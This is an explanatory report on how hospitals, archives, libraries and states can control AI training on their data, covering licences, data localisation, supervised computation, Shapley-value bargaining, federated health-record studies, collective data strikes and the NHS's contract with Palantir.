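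The National Library of Norway's *NB-License* (2026) allows users to sell products based on a model, but not to use it to recreate training text on purpose or to run a service that mainly replaces the newspapers. Users must pass these restrictions on to anyone who receives the model or a version of it, including a distilled model, which is one trained to imitate the original.

The library launched its first models trained on licensed newspapers on 10 August 2026, according to Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser*. It publishes its Borealis models in two versions and describes the "open" one as containing nothing from the newspaper agreement. If a court or a publisher later objected to the newspaper text, the library could still offer the open version. Any custodian that expects disputes could easily take the same precaution.

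Kopinor paid out the first 45 million kroner in September. It had also agreed terms for books with the library, according to its *Årsmelding 2025* (2026). The state, which paid for all this, then changed course. In *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026), published on 14 October, Kopinor protested to the culture minister that the government was abruptly halting the project. The government can prevent the next model by ending its funding, but nothing in the agreement would withdraw the models already released.

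### Giving the books away

Harvard University's library instead released the text of out-of-copyright books, which it identified using HathiTrust's records, as a dataset called Institutional Books 1.0. Open Source Initiative's *A new paradigm for publishing library collections* lists developing general-purpose AI models among the dataset's main uses. Fortune (2025) put the dataset at 242 billion tokens, less than 1% of the more than 30 trillion that Meta reported for one of its models.

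Once somebody has downloaded the dataset, Harvard can't inspect what they train, stop a release or take the text back. It has no copyright claim either, because the books are in the public domain. But outsiders can examine the training text. They can count the languages in it, look for errors, and check whether a model repeats passages. With a locked archive, only the custodian and its approved researchers can do that.

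Other archives hold letters, photographs and oral histories that exist nowhere else, often from donors who set conditions. The University of Virginia and 11 other universities launched a voluntary *Statement of Shared Practice* (2026) on requests to train AI on such material. It calls training "a disposition decision, not an access decision", because an archive that lets a developer train a general model permanently gives up control of the material. Signatories prefer retrieval, in which a model looks up documents when someone asks a question and the documents stay with the archive. If the archive removes a letter, future answers will no longer draw on it. Signatories presume against approving broad commercial training, but each makes its own decision. The statement lapses after 12 months unless they renew it.

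Virginia's own protocol goes further and claims a "Right to Stop", under which an archive could demand the destruction of a model. Authors Alliance's *Library and Archives 101* opposes the idea. It accepts limits on sensitive items, such as papers that could endanger a living person, but objects to limits based on the technology a reader uses. It argues that libraries don't ask readers to forget what they have learned, and that rules aimed at large companies will burden small research groups most. It also argues that an archive hoping to sell access has a reason to keep its collection closed to everyone.

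The last point is the hardest for archives to answer, because material already free online has no price. The comparison with readers is weaker, since no reader can reproduce a whole archive for millions of people. Authors Alliance also defends libraries' reluctance to sort users by purpose, but its own Transparent Books project is for non-commercial use only. In practice, both sides accept that a project's purpose sometimes matters, but they disagree about whether an archive should enforce that purpose after the reader has left.

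### Storage in the country and computation under supervision

States can go beyond contracts and make rules that bind everyone in their territory. Two kinds of rule are easily confused. Data localisation requires companies to store certain data inside the country. Supervised computation requires them to use the data in an environment controlled by a public body or someone it has approved.

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal information and "important data" gathered in mainland China on machines there, and to undergo a security assessment before sending it abroad. A company can comply by renting servers in Shanghai and training a model on them. The storage rule doesn't require an official to see the code or test the model. Whether the company may send the model's weights abroad depends on whether they count as data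 that the law covers.

Under supervised computation, a public body can refuse a job, watch it run and check what leaves. NHS England had this kind of control over Foresight. The European Health Data Space Regulation combines such control with a rule on location. Developers must work in a secure environment, and access bodies must process personal health data inside the EU or in a country whose data protection the European Commission has accepted as adequate.

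The Genomic Data Infrastructure project, which began in 2022 with EU funding, also set out to link European countries' stores of genomes so that researchers could analyse them without moving the data. As in a federation of hospitals, a country that refuses to run a job withholds only its own genomes.

### China's trusted data spaces

China's National Data Administration published a five-year action plan for "trusted data spaces" in November 2024. These are shared systems in which companies, cities or industries use one another's data under agreed rules. The plan calls for operators to verify participants, control how they use the data and record that use. Its suggested tools include computation on protected data, usage controls and blockchain records. It aims for more than 100 spaces by 2028, and the agency selected the first pilots in 2025.

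A hospital in such a space could set terms that let a developer train a model but not take it out. The plan encourages these agreements but does not give every data provider a right to inspect or refuse a finished model. Its main aim is economic. The government wants more data to circulate, so a provider that refused most requests would be working against the programme.

The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, give Chinese officials much more direct power over models. They apply to services offered to the public in China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. When officials inspect a service, the provider must explain where the training data came from, how people labelled it and how the algorithm works. A provider that finds illegal content must stop the service from producing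 it, including by training the model further.

These are powers to inspect a model and require a change in its behaviour, and few hospitals anywhere have them. They come from control of the market rather than the data, and they apply no matter where the developer trained the model.

### American limits on foreign access

The United States has focused on who receives data. The Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, which took effect in April 2025, as issued named China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela as countries of concern. It restricts or prohibits deals that would give these countries, or people and companies tied to them, access to data such as the genomes of more than 100 Americans or the health records of more than 10,000. These limits apply even if the data is encrypted or names are removed. The rule does not generally require anyone to store data in the United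 States.

In one of the rule's examples, a company trains a chatbot on Americans' health records and sells access to it abroad, including to its parent company in a country of concern. If the company knows, or should know, that users could extract the records by prompting the chatbot, the sale counts as a prohibited transfer of data. The rule therefore lets the government block a foreign sale because a model can reveal its training data, but not because it gives dangerous advice.

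NIH made a similar change that month, barring institutions in those countries from its controlled-access repositories. The ban determines only who can compute on the data, and approved American teams must still follow NIH's separate terms on models. Researchers in Beijing can't apply, however careful they are.

| Rule or programme | What it mainly decides | Power over a trained model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
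| China's storage rule | Where companies keep certain data | None, unless the weights count as that data | In force since 2017 |
| China's trusted data spaces | Who may use data, and on what terms | Whatever the participants agree | Pilots selected in 2025 |
| China's measures on generative AI | Which services the public may use | Officials can inspect it and require changes | In force since 2023 |
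| US rule on bulk data | Which foreign parties may obtain data | Can block foreign access if the model reveals records | In force since 2025 |
| NIH's ban on countries of concern | Who may enter its repositories | None in itself | In force since 2025 |
| European Health Data Space | Who computes, where, and what leaves | An access body can refuse an export that contains personal data | Permits from 2029 |

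Only one row includes an explicit check by the data custodian on what leaves, and that check concerns privacy. No row describes a new right for a hospital to reject a model because it performs poorly.

### Whose interests the control serves

A state that can require changes to a model can use that power against its own citizens. China's measures forbid content that undermines state power and require services to uphold "core socialist values". Inspections that could reveal a dangerous medical model can therefore also be used to make a history model omit a massacre. Officials who control the data can censor less visibly by removing records before training begins. The developer may never learn that the records existed, and an audit of the training would show that it ran as approved.

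Rules on where data is kept can also protect domestic companies. A foreign developer that must store data locally has to buy computing in that country, often from local firms. China's 2019 regulations on human genetic resources bar foreign organisations from collecting them in China and require foreign researchers to work with a Chinese partner. The rule may protect patients from exploitation, and it guarantees Chinese institutions a place in the research. American limits likewise protect people from foreign surveillance and keep valuable data away from companies in a rival country.

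Democracies with independent courts have safeguards against abuse, but secrecy can weaken them. European access bodies will have to publish their refusals with reasons, so a rejected researcher can compare cases. Norway's agreement is less open about removals. Newspapers may ask the library to remove articles for defamation, data protection or any other reason they consider relevant, and the library must comply. It keeps a list of deletions, but the agreement gives only rights holders access to it, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether a newspaper had removed a libel or an embarrassing story.

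## How much bargaining power a custodian's data gives

A state can order a developer to change a model, but a hospital or archive usually has to bargain. Refusing access to its data gives it bargaining power only if the developer would be worse off without that data.

A custodian's bargaining power depends on how much more valuable a company's model would be with the custodian's data than the best model the company could build without it. Suppose a hospital will admit a company's training job only if the company agrees to test every later version of the model on younger women, which would cost the company £3 million. The company will leave if the hospital's records would add £2 million to the model's value, but it will probably agree if they would add £10 million.

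That difference changes as the project goes on. Once the company has paid for training inside the hospital's secure research environment, it would lose that money too if the hospital refused to release the model. A company that foresees this will ask for a promise of release before it starts. After the model's weights have left that environment, the company risks only its future access to the hospital's records.

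### Why data is hard to withhold

*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) considers how control over data could help govern the most advanced AI models, and what makes such control difficult. Data is non-rival, so one developer can use a record without reducing what is left for others. It is often non-excludable, because copying costs almost nothing and owners struggle to keep others from using the data once copies exist. Developers can also increasingly train on synthetic data generated by other models.

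Compute-to-data restores a custodian's ability to exclude developers from its records, since they can't use the records without access to the environment. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats such technical limits as a governance tool equal to written rules. But restricting access to the original data doesn't control existing copies, such as the downloads that stayed on researchers' computers when UK Biobank closed its platform.

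Copies of a dataset become outdated if the custodian keeps adding to it. Hospital records downloaded in 2022 include no patients who took a drug launched in 2025, and they don't show what happened after 2022 to the patients they include. A hospital that adds records every day therefore regains some exclusivity over time, while an archive of nineteenth-century letters doesn't.

Trained models can leak, just as data can, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classes model weights as excludable only until they do. If the model can generate artificial records, a developer who has the weights may have less need to return to the custodian for real ones. Thakur and Hausenloy, in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data*, warn that synthetic data could weaken attempts to govern AI by controlling data.

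### What a model loses when records are missing

Extra training data usually helps a model less and less as the total grows. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, found that models trained on medical records follow power laws, in which performance depends on the amount of data, computing or model size raised to a fixed power. As an illustration, suppose that a model's error depends on the number of records $n$ as follows:

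$$\text{error} = c \times n^{-0.1}$$

Here $c$ is a constant. If a fraction $f$ of the records is missing, the error is $(1-f)^{-0.1}$ times as large as it is with all of them. Suppose ten hospitals of equal size have similar patients, and a model trained on all their records is wrong about 100 of every 1,000 patients.

| Hospitals that refuse | Records left | Rise in error | Patients wrong per 1,000 |
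|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1% | 101 |
| 5 | 50% | 7% | 107 |
| 9 | 10% | 26% | 126 |
| 10 | None | No model | No model |

If one hospital refuses, the developer's model makes one more mistake per 1,000 patients, assuming an exponent of −0.1. With an exponent of −0.3, losing one hospital would raise the error by 3% and losing five would raise it by 23%. The hospitals would then have more power, but one hospital alone would still not have much.

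The formula also assumes that the missing records resemble the ones that remain. Suppose a registry holds the only 300 cases of a rare disease among a million records. According to the formula, losing them would raise the overall error by about 0.003%, but the model would have no examples of the disease. The registry therefore has almost no bargaining power with a company that wants a general model of hospital admissions, but a great deal with one that wants to diagnose that disease.

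### Measuring one hospital's contribution

The most direct way to measure what a hospital contributes is to train the model with and without its records and compare the scores. This is called the leave-one-out value. If $v(N)$ is the score of a model trained by all the hospitals, the value of hospital $i$ is

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Suppose hospitals A and B treat similar patients, while hospital C treats people with an unusual disease. The table gives a model's improvement over guessing, in points.

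| Hospitals that take part | Improvement |
|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 10 |
| C alone | 4 |
| A and B | 11 |
| A and C, or B and C | 14 |
| All three | 15 |

Without hospital C, the improvement falls from 15 to 11, so hospital C's leave-one-out value is 4. Without hospital A, it falls only to 14, because hospital B's records can nearly replace hospital A's. Hospitals A and B are therefore worth 1 point each by this measure. The three values add up to 6, although the hospitals together produced an improvement of 15.

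The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides up the whole 15. It imagines the hospitals joining one at a time, records how much each adds when it joins, and averages this over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $S$ is the group that has already joined and $n$ is the number of hospitals. Hospital A adds 10 points if it joins before hospital B and 1 point if it joins afterwards. Each case occurs in half the orders, so hospital A's value is 5.5, and hospital B's is the same. Hospital C adds 4 points in every order, so its value is 4. The three values add up to 5.5 + 5.5 + 4 = 15.

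Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou applied this method to training data in *Data Shapley* (2019) and found that it identified the most valuable records better than leave-one-out did. The Shapley value is arguably also a fairer way to divide a payment among hospitals. But a hospital that judges its power to refuse by its Shapley value can be misled. Hospital A has a higher Shapley value than hospital C, yet the developer would lose only 1 point if hospital A left and 4 if hospital C did.

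Computing the exact Shapley value also takes a lot of processing, because every possible group must be scored. Ten hospitals form 1,023 groups, and 20 form more than a million. Researchers therefore estimate the value from a sample of groups or from the updates that sites send during training.

A developer who runs the server of an ordinary federation can make such estimates, but a member that sees only its own updates can't, so the developer may know what a hospital's records are worth when the hospital does not. A hospital could ask for the leave-one-out result before it negotiates a renewal, both overall and for separate groups of patients, since records with a small overall value may have a large one for a rare disease.

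### Evidence from pooled and federated records

In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) had permission to pool records from three American hospital systems, so they could compare training at one site, across a federation and on all the data together. The records covered 122,251 intensive care patients at the University of Chicago Medical Center, Northwestern Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center.

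Like Foresight, the models learn to predict the next event in a patient's history. A simple classifier then uses a model's summary of the first 24 hours to predict 12 later outcomes, such as death or the need for a ventilator. The table shows average scores for models that went through the training data once. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Records used to train the model | Tested at Chicago | Tested at Northwestern | Tested at Beth Israel |
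|---|---|---|---|
| The site's own | 0.770 | 0.794 | 0.798 |
| One other site's (the better of the two) | 0.770 | 0.783 | 0.772 |
| All three, federated | 0.770 | 0.790 | 0.784 |
| All three, pooled | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.808 |

The margins of error are between about 0.01 and 0.015, so only the larger differences are meaningful. Even so, the table suggests that ordinary records give a hospital little bargaining power. At Chicago, a model trained only on Northwestern's patients did as well as one trained on Chicago's own. Federated training did no better than local training at any of the three sites.

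Longer training made pooling look even less useful. Models that went through their own site's data five times averaged 0.810, and pooling raised this only to 0.816. For Chicago, pooling meant more than five times as many patients, which under the formula above would have cut the error by about 16%. But the gap between Chicago's score and a perfect one shrank by only 2%, from 0.199 to 0.195. The comparison is rough, because the score measures how well a model ranks patients by risk rather than its error rate, but it suggests that another hospital's records don't fully substitute for more records from the model's own hospital.

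Burkhart and colleagues also varied the amount of local data. When the local model was trained on few patients, a federated model trained at the other two sites usually beat it. The local model became competitive at roughly 3,000 patients, though the number differed between sites. A hospital with tens of thousands of patients can therefore do without the federation fairly easily and can credibly threaten to leave, but the other sites may not mind much if it does.

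Waxler and colleagues trained models on a far larger scale. Most of the team works for Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to hospitals. Epic's Cosmos database combines de-identified records of more than 300 million patients from 310 health systems. The team used the records of 118 million of these patients to train three models called Comet, with 62 million, 119 million and 1 billion parameters. On 78 tasks, the models generally matched or beat models built for a single task, and larger versions did better. However, even the largest did worse than the specialised models at predicting heart disease and strokes in patients with high cholesterol.

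These results are compatible with the small gains from pooling three hospitals' data. Burkhart and colleagues kept the model fixed at 77 million parameters, whereas the Comet models grew in size, computing and training data together. The Comet scores therefore show that a developer with a huge pool of data can make good use of a larger model, but not how much any one health system contributed. An average member of Cosmos supplies about 0.3% of the records, and by the formula, losing them would raise the error by 0.03%.

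Only contributing health systems can use Cosmos data and the tools built on it, according to Waxler and colleagues, so a member that left would probably lose more than Epic would. The participants elect a council that governs the pool, and members are likely to have more influence by acting through it than by threatening to leave one at a time.

Comet also shows how a trained model might partly replace records. When it simulated a year for 20,000 patients, diagnoses, medicines and tests appeared about as often as they actually did for those patients, and in similar combinations. The simulations started from real patient histories, so the model did not invent whole patients. Before releasing such a model, a custodian should still consider whether developers could use its output in place of the custodian's data.

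### Refusing together

Hospitals with similar data may have little bargaining power alone, but they can gain more by refusing as a group. In the three-hospital example, the developer loses 1 point if only hospital A leaves and 11 points if hospitals A and B leave together.

Nicholas Vincent and colleagues developed this idea for the users of technology companies in *Data Leverage* (2021). The paper describes three ways people can put pressure on a company through the data it depends on. They can withhold or delete their data (a data strike), supply misleading data (data poisoning), or give their data to a competitor ("conscious data contribution").

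Poisoning is not an option for a hospital, since a model trained on false records could harm patients. Contributing data to a competitor may be more effective than a strike, because the first records improve a model most. In the ten-hospital illustration, if two hospitals refuse to take part, the developer's error rises by only 2%. If those two train a rival's model instead, the rival's error is only 17% higher than that of a model trained on all ten.

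The same arithmetic makes a strike hard to maintain. While all ten hospitals refuse, the developer has no model. Once one gives in, the developer has a model whose error is 26% above the best it could achieve with all ten. A second hospital brings that down to 17%, and the tenth lowers the error by only 1%. The developer can therefore pay the first hospital well and the last one hardly anything. Each hospital has a reason to settle before the others do, and waiting is riskier because the others have the same reason.

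Hospitals can reduce this temptation by signing an agreement not to negotiate alone, or by letting one body license all their records, as Kopinor does for Norwegian newspapers. Hospitals that sell access may need legal advice first, because competition law can forbid sellers from jointly boycotting a customer. In the European Union, a strike will be much less effective from 2029, when an access body can require hospitals to supply their data.

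Even a complete strike works only if the developer has no other starting point, such as an existing model. In the Norwegian experiment, protected text made little difference when training started from an existing model.

### Who pays for a refusal

When a custodian refuses to let developers train on its data, patients may miss out on a useful model. According to *Rethinking AI data from scraping to sustainable and ethical data sharing*, on the OECD's AI policy site, much valuable data stays locked on private servers because of worries about legal risk and confidentiality. The loss is hard to measure because the models that developers might have trained on that data don't exist.

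Burkhart and colleagues found that hospitals with few records of their own gained most from sharing, while large hospitals gained little. This suggests that if several large hospitals left a federation to win better terms, their own models might get only slightly worse, but a small hospital might lose the only good model it could get.

A registry that holds the only records of a rare disease has the most power to demand fair tests, a low price or a right to inspect the model. Its refusal also does the most harm, because no other data can replace those records. The developer may therefore doubt that a registry set up to help these patients would block research on their disease. A threat to delay the project or take it to another developer is more believable, because patients might still get a model.

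Agreeing to everything is also risky, because the registry gives up its best chance to insist on a correction if the model performs badly for its patients. The registry can ask for an acceptance test, which would burden the developer far less than losing the data would.

### Dependence on outside suppliers

A hospital has more bargaining power if it can train a model itself, but to do so it needs computers, software and people who can run them. If an outside company supplies these, as one partly did for Foresight, that company has leverage too.

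The NHS Federated Data Platform shows how hard it can be to replace such a supplier. It links records across NHS systems so that staff can schedule operations, manage waiting lists and plan services. It is not designed for training research models. In November 2023, NHS England awarded the contract, worth up to £330 million over seven years, to a group of companies led by Palantir, an American data analytics firm.

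On paper, the NHS has extensive control. NHS England's *Contract explainer* says that Palantir may process data only on NHS instructions and may not use it to develop products, for example by training an AI model. The NHS can export its data at any time and take over the service in an emergency. Patients' main records stay in other systems. NHS England also owns the common data model it commissioned for the platform, but Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry, the software the platform runs on.

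Each hospital trust that uses the NHS Federated Data Platform has its own version and controls who can see the data in it (Powell, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, 2026). But a trust didn't choose the supplier and can't replace it for the NHS as a whole. The government told Parliament in January 2026 that it had not formally made the platform compulsory but that national planning guidance reinforced its role (Parallel Parliament, *NHS England*, 2026).

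Control also depends on accurate information about who has access. In June 2026 a health minister apologised because NHS England had misinformed the National Data Guardian, who advises on the confidentiality of patients' data, about access to the platform. The minister said it was a documentation error that had not affected the safeguards (Digital Health, *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access*, 2026).

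NHS England was committed to Palantir only until March 2027 and had to give notice by December 2026 if it wanted to leave then. Two parliamentary committees recommended that it leave. One of them argued in June that the public sector relied too heavily on a few American companies and that this dependence was not inevitable (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026)).

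Health minister James Frith told MPs on 16 November 2026 that the government had decided to keep Palantir until 2029, according to *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026). Frith called the two-year extension "a bridge, not the destination" and said the NHS must avoid "over-dependence" on one technology. The next contract will emphasise open standards, and Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid for it.

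A government review found that changing suppliers within four months would be too disruptive, according to press reports cited in Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026). The campaign group Foxglove called that reasoning "nonsense", because the contract requires Palantir to support a handover for up to 24 months after it ends.

Foxglove's point is strong, since the NHS would not have had to switch everything off in March. But a handover also needs a new supplier or an NHS team ready to take over. The government had not yet invited bids, so the NHS had no replacement ready by the date when it could use its legal right to leave.

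Foxglove sees this as the lock-in it had warned about for years. *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (Hegarty, 2026) adds that Palantir's chief lobbyist emailed MPs on the morning of the announcement, calling the extension a "certainty" and explaining how the company would use the time to prepare for future contracts. The email is weak evidence that Palantir had always expected to stay, because newspapers had reported the government's plan ten days earlier, but it does show that the company also sees the extension as a chance to improve its position.

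The timetable could put the NHS in the same position again. Formal procurement is due to begin in the second half of 2027 and take 18 months. If it starts in July, it will finish in January 2029, about two months before the two-year extension runs out, but any start after September would be too late. The NHS would then need Palantir's handover support or another extension, and the original contract allows two more one-year extensions.
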